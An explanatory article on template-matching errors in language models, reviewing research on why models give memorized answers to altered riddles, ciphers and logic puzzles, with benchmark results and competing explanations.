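# Why language models recite memorized answers to altered problems

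## The error and three explanations for it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer most famous riddles correctly. But when someone changes a riddle so that its usual answer no longer fits, the models often give that answer anyway. The same thing happens with logic puzzles, mathematics problems and moral dilemmas, and researchers have proposed several explanations for it.

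*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the error with a riddle about a cowboy. In the familiar version, he rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the changed version, he arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday. No trick is needed to explain this, since Monday is three days after Friday, but a model that makes the error still answers that the horse is named Friday.

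The original problem is the familiar version, the altered problem is the changed version, and the stock answer is the memorized one, here the horse. A template-matching error is giving the stock answer, or the stock reasoning behind it, to an altered problem that it does not fit. A matched pair is two versions of a problem that differ only in the detail being tested.

The stock answer to the altered cowboy riddle is unnecessary but still possible, because a horse named Friday could leave on a Monday. In the version Fascendini and colleagues tested, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, and their more lenient scoring accepts a horse named Sunday. In other pairs of original and altered riddles, the stock answer is wrong. For example, the answer to "What lives if you feed it and dies if you give it water?" is fire, but in the altered version water makes it thrive,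 so the right answer is a plant.

The error is fairly general. All nine models in that study did worse on altered riddles than on the originals, though Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) also reports near-perfect scores on classic puzzles and sharp drops on altered ones. Difficulty is a poor explanation, because any of these models can easily count three days on from Friday.

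### How a model comes to have an answer ready

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete.

Developers build this ability in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text a little more probable. A riddle that appears thousands of times with the same answer produces thousands of adjustments toward that answer. A variant that someone made up last week isn't in the text, so it produces no adjustments.

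What comes out of pretraining is a base model. It continues text, and it may continue a question with an answer or with four more questions. Developers then train it to converse and follow instructions, which turns it into a chat model. Much of this later work is preference training: people, or models standing in for them, rate alternative responses, and the training makes the higher-rated kinds of response more probable. (Usage varies. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, write "base" for chat models that answer without first reasoning at length, which is a different thing.)

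Many chat models have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. This doesn't reliably prevent template-matching errors. When Jang and colleagues tested models on a set of altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, answered 68% correctly with thinking off and 37% with thinking on. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% either way. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may well behave differently. Fascendini and colleagues tested more recent models, all without thinking, so their results don't show whether it helps.

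Tokens influence one another through the model's attention mechanism. For each token, the model computes weights over the text up to that point and takes in information from each earlier token in proportion to its weight. The weights add up to one, so when one phrase gets a large share, less remains for the rest of the question.

To measure how strongly a model leans toward one of two answers, researchers often use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied questions where the choice is between walking and driving, and used the score

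s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

If the model gives "walk" a probability of 90% and "drive" 10%, then s is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. At equal probabilities s is zero, and with the percentages swapped it is −2.2. This scale is convenient because separate influences on an answer can add together. If one further fact in the question lowers the score by 2, s falls from 2.2 to 0.2 and the probability of "walk" falls from 90% to 55%, which is a big change but still leaves "walk" as the likelier answer.

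### Three explanations

One explanation is a frequency prior, a tendency to favor text and tasks that were common in pretraining. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that because language models are fundamentally systems for predicting internet text, they should do better when the task and the correct answer are common than when they are rare, even on problems where frequency should not matter. On this view, an altered riddle is hard because it is a rare problem with a rare answer, worded almost exactly like a very common problem with a very common answer.

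The forum post *the base model lens* applies the idea to the riddle of the surgeon. In the original riddle, a father dies in a car crash, his son goes to the hospital, and the surgeon refuses to operate on "my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. The post argues, without experimental evidence, that because pretraining text contains many copies of this riddle and very few variants, the model learns to associate the riddle with "the mother" and gets almost no examples where that answer is wrong. The association survives later training and, on an altered version, overrides the model's more general ability to reason. The post also reports that models can detect the changed wording and still give the stock answer. If so, failing to detect the change can't fully explain the error.

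The cue explanation holds that a word, phrase or number in the question (the cue) is strongly associated with a particular answer, and that this association outweighs everything else in the question. The standard example is a question that spread across social media in February 2026, rather than a famous riddle. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Li and colleagues describe the question as a contest between a salient cue (the short distance) and an unstated requirement. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) uses the term "salience bias" for the same failure, and attributes wrong replies from Gemini and DeepSeek to the explicit figure of 50 meters.

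Probably no model had memorized an answer to this question when it first circulated, so the failure isn't strictly a template-matching error. It suggests that a phrase can lead a model to the wrong answer even when the model hasn't memorized an original problem. The opening words of a famous riddle might have the same effect.

The scripted-response explanation attributes the error mainly to preference training. Raters may well prefer certain replies to certain kinds of question, such as balance on a moral dilemma or caution on a medical question. If training rewards those replies often enough, the model may learn to give them to every question of that kind, with little regard for the details. Suppose a user describes a runaway trolley heading for five people, and a lever that would send it down an empty track. This is not a dilemma, because pulling the lever saves everyone. A model with a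 script for trolley problems might still explain that philosophers disagree about sacrificing one person to save five, and decline to choose.

A script can be hard to spot because it can also produce correct answers. Li and colleagues point out that a model may answer "drive" to the car-wash question because it accounts for the car having to be there, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to questions of this sort. A matched pair of questions separates the two possibilities. If the second question is whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card, where the car isn't needed, a model with the safe habit still answers "drive". Li and colleagues limit their claims to behavior, so they leave open whether this kind of habit comes from preference training or from somewhere else.

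### What each explanation predicts

These explanations concern different stages, so all three can be true of a single reply. The frequency prior describes what the model learned in pretraining, the cue describes what triggers the answer, and the script describes what later training added. For example, the model may have learned in pretraining to associate the cowboy with the horse, the words "rides into town on Friday" may trigger that association, and preference training, which can concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, may make a likely reply nearly certain. It is still unsettled how much each contributes and for which problems, and the explanations make different predictions about this.

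| Explanation | Where errors should be most frequent | Base model compared with chat model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency prior | Where the original problem is most common in pretraining text | Errors already occur in the base model |
| Cue | Where the phrase or number is present and strong, even in problems the model has never seen | No firm prediction, since a cue could gain its strength at either stage |
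| Scripted response | On sensitive subjects and requests for advice | Errors appear or grow after preference training |

The predictions are hard to separate in an experiment. A famous riddle is common in pretraining text and also full of distinctive phrases, so the frequency prior and the cue explain a model's failure on the altered version about equally well. Separating these two explanations requires varying the phrase while holding the problem's fame fixed, or varying the fame while holding the phrase fixed. Errors in a base model would show that preference training isn't necessary for the error, but would do little to decide between the other two explanations.

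The theory also has a gap, because McCoy and colleagues left the later stages of training out of their analysis. They conjectured that pretraining does more to shape a model because it is much longer. That may be right for riddles, but it is less obviously right for moral questions, where raters are likely to judge the manner of the reply, among other things.

### The mistyping reading

A rival explanation is that the model treats the altered problem as a mistyped copy of the original and answers the question the user probably meant to ask. The stock answer would then not be a mistake. A model would give the stock answer under this explanation too, so the answer alone can't rule it out.

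Linguists have a formal account of how a sensible listener makes such corrections, the noisy-channel model. In the version in *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), the listener combines two quantities. One is the probability that an intended message m would come out as the words u that the listener received. The other is the probability that anyone would mean m in the first place:

P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

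Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask the original cowboy riddle 1,000 times for every time someone asks the Monday version on purpose, and that one in 100 people who mean the original writes "Monday" by mistake. Then ten people write "Monday" by accident for every one who means it, so the horse is more likely to be the answer they want. The frequency prior depends on a similar imbalance, but under that explanation the model is merely repeating what it has seen most rather than making a sensible guess about the user.

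This reading has some support. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested ChatGPT on odd sentences. It was more likely to treat the daughter as the recipient in "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which a single missing "to" would explain, than in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". People make similar corrections. People also vary and misquote riddles. In *Cowboy Riddle*, from the USC Digital Folklore Archives, a student tells of a cowboy who came on Friday, stayed two days and left on Wednesday, and the horse's name is still Friday. Unlike the Monday version, that telling still needs the trick. *The base model lens* is meant to quote an altered surgeon riddle but prints the ordinary one, to which "the mother" is the right answer.

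But the explanation that the model believes it misread the question fits other cases poorly. Jang and colleagues found that models in thinking mode often attribute an unusual condition to a typo or a translation error, which they call "Input Distrust". In one case the puzzle stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs), and the model took that statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. People don't type a sentence like that by accident, so the supposed typo looks more like a justification for a solution the model was already going to give.

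Jang and colleagues also added a note to altered mathematics problems, stating that they contained no typographical errors and that the model must follow the instructions as written. Scores rose somewhat, but the models still fell back on familiar solutions. If treating the alterations as typos were the main cause, the note should have removed most of the errors, unless the models discounted the note too. The typo explanation also cannot account for errors on the car-wash question, which has no famous original for the user to have mistyped.

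## The argument from next-word prediction

The frequency prior is part of a broader proposal about how to study language models. McCoy and colleagues, whose argument also appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, recommend first identifying the problem that shaped a system, then asking what habits that problem would produce. Biologists reason this way about animals. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and retrieves them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds, and someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this difference.

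For a language model, that problem is predicting text, and it does every other job, such as sorting a list or applying a formula, with whatever abilities it gained from learning to predict. McCoy and colleagues infer from this that improbable cases are harder for a model than probable cases that take the same work. They don't claim that the model is incapable of the improbable ones.

### Three probabilities and a simple cipher

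The running example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu", and with a shift of 13 it becomes "png". To decode a message, you count back the same number of places. The procedure is the same for every shift and every message, so a person who can decode one message can probably decode any other.

McCoy and colleagues expect a model to be less consistent, and they name three probabilities that should affect it:

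- The probability of the task is how often a random sample of text would illustrate it. A shift of 13 is fairly common because people on internet forums use it to hide hints and spoilers. A shift of 2 is about 60 times rarer, so the model has had far fewer examples to learn from.
- The probability of the output is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question was.
- The probability of the input is the same quantity for the text that the user supplies. It should matter less, mainly when the model needs a fact about that particular input.

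The argument about outputs uses Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input is equivalent to finding the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, only one sentence could have produced the coded message, so the first term is zero for every other sentence and should determine the answer alone. But a model learns this term from examples and is unlikely to estimate it perfectly, which leaves several sentences with some probability. The second term then favors the one that looks most like ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem the model has to solve. They don't suppose that the model literally calculates the two terms, but they expect its behavior to show the same bias however it arrives at an answer.

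They tested this by changing one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences. One sentence became "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" With a shift of 13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" would be "bja", so the code isn't ambiguous, but GPT-4 decoded it as "own". Across the set, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 gave the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. This is the paper's closest experiment to an altered riddle, because the text is one word away from a much more probable version.

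### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got wrong

The full study covered eleven tasks, each with a single right answer, and tested the two OpenAI models as they stood in mid-2023. To vary the probability of a sentence, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the result. The least probable outputs are therefore strings of words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Some of GPT-4's scores were:

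| Task | What varied | Probable or common case | Improbable or rare case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | Output | 83% | 28% |
| Translating English into Pig Latin | Task (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |
| Applying a linear formula | Task (Celsius to Fahrenheit, or a near neighbor) | 33% | 0% |
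| Sorting words | Task (alphabetical or reverse order) | 80% | 32% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Giving a public figure's birthday | Input | 99% | 23% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words beginning with a vowel, but that difference nearly halved GPT-4's score. The formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is no harder, but hardly anyone has a reason to write that formula down.

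Two comparisons make it unlikely that the rare tasks are harder in some way nobody has noticed. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which is common because Julius Caesar used it, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It's hard to think of a kind of difficulty that would produce that order. The second comparison is between sorting words and sorting numbers. The phrase "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common in web text as "reverse alphabetical order", whereas the phrases for ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers equally well in both directions.

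The probability of the input had a weaker effect, as predicted. It made no significant difference to GPT-4's performance on word reversal, Pig Latin and acronyms, but it mattered a great deal for birthdays, which a model can't work out and must have learned.

The errors also fit the theory. On shifts that GPT-4 had barely learned, it often produced a famous text unrelated to the message. It decoded one sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The less a model has learned about how the input determines the output, the more its answer depends on which text is common in general.

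McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning and other later training out of their analysis, but OpenAI had put both of the tested models through it. The experiments therefore show that finished chat models are sensitive to probability. The claim that pretraining causes this sensitivity depends on the theory and on the match with text counts. Those counts are approximate because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so McCoy and colleagues used two public collections, C4 and the Pile. In C4 a shift of 13 is by far the most common, but GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3, perhaps because its training text had a different mixture of sources.

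### Models trained to reason

If training on prediction causes the problem, training on something else might reduce it. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early test of this because OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in a long chain of reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 a subset of the original tasks.

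o1 did much better overall, but output probability still affected its accuracy. On the shift cipher, it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. That gap of 45 percentage points was larger than GPT-4's gap of 38.

The effect of task frequency was smaller for o1, which scored about as well on rare versions of the original tasks as on common ones. But many of those scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a gap, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When the hidden sentence was improbable, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but this rarer task took far more reasoning tokens than using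 the first letters.

Musawi and Lu (2025) found a similar pattern in a smaller test, reported in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. They asked GPT-4o, a chat model without this kind of training, to decode 25 short texts at each of several shifts. With real English words, it got 100% right at a shift of 3, 80% at a shift of 6 and 68% at a shift of 9. With nonsense words, the scores were 28%, 40% and 32%, so the improbable output lowered accuracy more than the rare task did, and Caesar's shift of 3 no longer had an advantage.

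Two reasoning models doubted their own decoding of the nonsense words. QwQ-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, kept questioning its decoded text because it wasn't English, ran out of tokens and scored zero. DeepSeek-R1 had similar doubts on the one message that Musawi and Lu gave it to decode, but it got the answer right. These doubts resemble the "Input Distrust" that Jang and colleagues found in altered puzzles. Extra reasoning gives a model more chances to notice that an answer is odd, even when the answer is correct.

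Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, so the accuracy figures are out of date, and the order in which the effects faded is more informative. Reasoning removed most of the penalty for rare tasks, if they were easy, but much less of the penalty for improbable answers.

### The odds for an altered riddle

The same reasoning can be applied to an altered riddle with a toy calculation. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the original wording of a riddle is 1,000 times as common in pretraining text as the altered wording. The two share nearly all their words, so only the changed detail can tell them apart. Suppose that, as far as the model can judge, this detail is 50 times as probable in the altered version as in the original. Then

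odds of the stock answer = 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 to 1

which is a probability of about 95%. In log-odds, the prior contributes 6.9 toward the stock answer, the changed detail takes away 3.9, and 3.0 remains.

| Strength of the evidence for the altered version | Odds, stock answer to correct answer | Probability of the stock answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the detail has no effect) | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
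| 50 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 1 to 2.5 | 29% |
| 20,000 | 1 to 20 | 5% |

To reverse the result, the evidence must be stronger than the imbalance in the text, which is a factor of 1,000 here. Two independent details of strength 50 would be enough, since their strengths multiply to 2,500. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the model switches abruptly from always giving the stock answer to never giving it when the evidence passes 1,000.

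By this calculation, an edit of the same strength should cause fewer errors in an obscure riddle than in a famous one. If the original were only 100 times as common as the altered version, the odds would be 2 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. Changing several details should also cause fewer errors than changing one.

The calculation doesn't explain why the evidence should be as weak as a factor of 50. For a careful reader, the statement that the cowboy left on Monday is almost conclusive evidence that he didn't leave on Friday, since the only other explanation is a misprint. That reader's factor might be many thousands, which would outweigh the prior. A large imbalance in the training text gives a model a strong default, but the model will follow it here only if it also gives too little weight to a plain statement in the question.

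The two quantities are also hard to tell apart from the model's output alone. A 95% probability for the stock answer is consistent with a ratio of 1,000 and evidence of 50, a ratio of 100 and evidence of 5, or a ratio of 20 and a detail that the model ignores completely. In the last case, the interesting failure is that the model ignores the detail, and frequency is only a small part of the explanation.

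One way around this is to remove the evidence and see which answers a model still prefers. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. No answer was better than any other, so any consistent preference had to come from the model, and all three models had one. Google's Gemma 3 4B put much of its probability on a single shift, which may reflect Caesar's use of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and toward larger shifts. The method assumes that the log-odds of an answer are the sum of a prior and the evidence in the prompt, as in the toy calculation. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this assumption by putting evidence back in.

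### From ciphers to riddles

Even if all of the cipher results hold, they show only that probability affects accuracy on tasks with one right answer. A model may name the cowboy's horse for a different reason, and the two cases differ in at least two important ways.

The first difference is in what the model is uncertain about. GPT-4 failed at a shift of 2 because it was bad at decoding that shift. Inability doesn't explain the cowboy error, since a model that can barely decode a cipher can still count from Friday to Monday. If probability causes the error, the uncertainty must be about whether the problem is a trick riddle or a plain question about dates. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calls such a failure "inference misalignment". The model has the knowledge it needs, but an association that was more frequent in pretraining overrides a condition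 stated in the prompt. The paper's behavioral tests suggest that this accounts for some false answers that might otherwise look like missing knowledge.

Task frequency made little difference to o1's accuracy on easy problems, and altered riddles are usually easy, so a model that reasons before answering should get most of them right. But thinking mode lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the altered puzzles of Jang and colleagues, so too little reasoning can't be the only cause of the errors there.

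The other difference is that a stock answer is probable only in response to its question, whereas McCoy and colleagues varied how probable an output was regardless of the question. "The horse is named Friday" is an uncommon sentence, except after a riddle about a cowboy riding into town. A stock answer looks more like another kind of error they noticed. When GPT-4 decoded messages with a shift of 2, it turned "decision" into "decryption", a much rarer word. The instructions had mentioned ciphers, and the model used a related word in its answer. The researchers point out that general probability can't explain this, because the model was relying on its input, but in the wrong way.

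Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, give a version of the odds calculation that allows for this. Their example is a question about a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was never associated with an act called the All-Stars. The candidates are Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues write the odds between the two answers as a product of two ratios:

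(prior strength of one association ÷ prior strength of the other) × (fit of the question's words with one ÷ their fit with the other)

The first ratio is the frequency prior. The second is close to what the cue explanation describes, because a phrase such as "Warner Bros. Records" may fit Clapton much better than Stewart even though it is true of both. If this is right, frequency and cues are two factors in one product, and which of them is responsible for an error depends partly on their sizes. The formula assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance and that the model's associations follow how often things occurred together in pretraining.

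Their measurements also suggest that a strong association isn't enough to cause an error. Associations between names and phrases were about as strong when the model answered correctly as when it didn't. The errors occurred when the rest of the question didn't outweigh those associations.

### Counts from pretraining text

The frequency prior is a claim about how often things appear in training data, which researchers can count for some open models. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted every number in the Pile and tested the arithmetic of models trained on it. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B was 78 percentage points more accurate at multiplication when the first number was in the most frequent tenth than when it was in the least frequent tenth. For addition, the gap was 17 points. Multiplication accuracy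 differed by more than 20 points even between 23 and 24.

Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, so they may be easier regardless of frequency. McCoy and colleagues controlled for this in a counting task by comparing each common number with its rarer neighbors. Models still did much better on the common numbers.

Other studies of this kind are harder to interpret. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared models' accuracy on tasks including translation and trivia with the number of relevant word sequences in their pretraining data. All but the smallest models generally did better when the data contained more of these sequences. But as the paper acknowledges, more relevant text could help a model to generalize as well as to memorize. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better on sentences from their pretraining data than on new ones. This is weaker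 counter-evidence than it seems, because several of the models were close to guessing at random on both, and having seen a sentence does little to help a model that can't do the task.

Testing whether frequency causes a model's answers requires changing the training data, because correlations can't show causation. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but the pretraining text mentioned France about three times as often. Early in training, the models picked whichever country they had seen more. Later they tended to pick by position, such as always choosing the country named first, and finally by actual size if they were given enough examples of the task. With ordinary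 text, the early preference for the more frequent country faded but never completely disappeared. It was much weaker when the researchers evened out how often each country appeared.

Chan and colleagues found the same sequence in OLMo-2 32B, a much larger open model, though they could only observe it there. At the earliest saved stage, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers on 15 of 18 versions of the task. For country size, the model began to answer by actual area after about 400 billion tokens of training, but the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models in the same family never did.

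This gives some reason to hope that larger models will outgrow the problem, but the small models learned to answer by actual size only when their training text contained enough correct examples. With too few, they still stopped answering by frequency but chose by position instead. Altered riddles are scarce almost by definition, so a model could learn to compare countries correctly and still rely on some shortcut for riddles.

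Two further training experiments measured how preference follows frequency. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models learned mathematics from text that mixed true rules with a consistent set of false ones. When 60% of the examples followed the false rules, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of test pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. Tong and colleagues continued the training of three existing models on facts about invented people and varied how often one fact appeared relative to a competing one. In all three, preference shifted toward the more frequent fact, but the effect was about ten times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. The same imbalance in the text can evidently affect preference by different amounts, so even an exact count wouldn't give us the "1,000" in the toy calculation.

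None of these studies counted how often each riddle appears in the training text. Fascendini and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They found that the better a model could continue a riddle word for word, the worse it did on the altered version. That is the direction the frequency prior predicts, but memorization is only a stand-in for frequency. OLMo-2 would allow a better test, since its pretraining text and intermediate versions are public. Researchers could count the copies of each riddle and check whether errors on the altered versions follow the counts. In a stronger experiment, they would invent new riddles, add some to the training text ten times and others ten thousand times, and then change one detail in each. They could assign the riddles to the two groups at random, so that the more frequent riddles would not also tend to have more distinctive wording.

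## Experiments that alter a well-known puzzle

Changing a riddle is much easier than counting its copies in training text. Researchers give a model the original and altered versions separately and compare its scores. The versions share a topic, a style and nearly all their words, so none of these can explain a difference in accuracy. If the altered version is easier, difficulty can't explain lower accuracy on it either.

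A gap between the two scores still doesn't prove that the model made template-matching errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can work out half of all puzzles of some kind and has memorized the answers to 80% of the famous ones. It will get 90% of the famous puzzles right (the 80% it remembers, plus half of the rest) but only 50% of the altered ones. The gap is 40 points, even though the model never gave an original puzzle's memorized answer to an altered version. To check for that error, researchers have to read the model's wrong answers or test the logic of the altered puzzles in wording that doesn't resemble the originals.

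### Hard puzzles made easy

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did both. They collected 97 logic puzzles and brainteasers that are common on the internet and edited each one by hand, changing as little as possible, until the answer should have been obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles". Four people graded the answers of ten models:

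| Model | Original puzzles correct | Altered puzzles correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

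Every model scored lower on the easy versions, by 13 points (o3) to 62 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Models that reason at length before answering mostly lost less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran with its thinking mode off, lost 29 points, about as many as o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

One of the originals puts 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to be one color, the other two counts must both be zero, so their difference must be zero too. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and repeatedly adding or subtracting 3 can't turn any of these into zero.

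The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the method of the original proof. It defined a quantity that meetings never change, found that an all-maroon island was consistent with it, and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. This argument rules out an all-purple or all-yellow island, but it doesn't show that the chameleons can reach the all-maroon one, and o1 never gave a sequence of meetings that would do so.

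Malek and colleagues use the term "context corruption" for material that a model wrongly carries over from the original puzzle or its solution. They looked for it in the answers of eight of the models, leaving out o3 and DeepSeek-R1 because these models often gave only a final answer. They found it in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers to altered puzzles, 38 of o1's and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the most extreme cases, the model gave almost exactly the original solution and so got the altered puzzle wrong. GPT-4o did this 31 times and o1 22 times.

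These counts would be hard to explain if the models were simply bad at easy puzzles. The model in the invented example would make many mistakes on altered puzzles, but they would have no particular connection to the originals. For each of the eight real models, more than 70% of the wrong answers contained carried-over material. GPT-4o also carried material over in 13 of the 19 answers it got right, so counting only wrong answers understates how often it followed the original. Deciding what counts as carried-over material requires human judgment, since reasoning can be superfluous without coming from another puzzle.

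### The same logic in new wording

For the 64 puzzles with numerical or other short answers, Malek and colleagues also prepared a third version. They had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite the altered puzzle in a new setting with the same logic, then checked and edited the results. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The puzzle is as easy as before, because the Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off, but nothing in the text would remind a reader of chameleons.

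| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, in new wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better when the wording was new. This comparison matters most because the two versions have the same logic and differ only in how closely they resemble a famous puzzle. The gains ranged from 5 points for o3, or about three more correct answers out of 64, to 19 points for GPT-4o. o3 also did slightly better on the altered puzzles than on the originals, so it shows little sign of reciting memorized answers on this subset.

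Rewording the altered puzzles to look unfamiliar didn't restore every model to its score on the originals. GPT-4o lost 25 points when the puzzles were altered and regained 19 with the new wording, but o1 lost 27 and regained only 9, still getting 41% of the supposedly obvious problems wrong. So a good part of o1's gap probably comes from memory raising its score on the originals, as in the invented example, rather than lowering it on the altered versions. Some of the easy problems may also be less obvious than their designers intended.

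Rewording might help for reasons unrelated to memory, for instance by making a problem clearer. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from eight mathematics, logic and coding benchmarks without changing the task, and tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Choosing the best rewrite of each problem after seeing the results raised accuracy by 27.6 points on average, so wording matters for ordinary problems too. But rewrites assigned at random changed accuracy by only 0.8 points, and when GPT-4o chose them with no information about which kinds had worked, accuracy fell by 5.6 points. Since an arbitrary rewrite doesn't usually help, rewriting alone is unlikely to explain a rise in all nine models. The comparison is imperfect, because Zhang and colleagues reorganized problems or removed detail, while the unpuzzles were moved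 to a new setting.

Unfamiliar wording doesn't always help, however. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, studied puzzles about what people can infer from one another's knowledge. In the best-known of these, some children have muddy foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks which children know whether they are muddy. The researchers used the usual settings for this and two other classic puzzles, and invented four new settings, such as gymnasts working out who has reached an Olympic final. They also altered the logic so that each person saw only a random selection of the others.

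When the logic was standard, most of the models they analyzed did about as well in the new settings as in the classic ones, so they weren't relying on the familiar text. When the logic was altered, every model's accuracy fell sharply. The altered puzzles are harder, so that fall alone doesn't show template matching. The effect of the setting is more informative. GPT-5 did better on the altered logic in new settings, as one would expect from the unpuzzles, but the smaller GPT-5-nano did better in the classic ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly in both. A familiar setting can evidently help a weaker model with a hard problem, even if it misleads a stronger one.

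### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues tested 30 pairs of riddles that involve almost no calculation. In one original, a horse on a 5-meter rope reaches food 15 meters away because the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. In the altered version, the rope ties the horse to a post, and the food is 3 meters away. In another original, the question is what you call a fly without wings, and the answer is "a walk". In the altered version, the fly has wings, and the answer is "a fly".

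The nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times, adding one sentence of explanation each time. The prompt called the questions "word problems" and didn't mention riddles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and judged from the explanations whether the model had taken the question literally or looked for a trick. A person who graded 240 of the answers mostly agreed with it.

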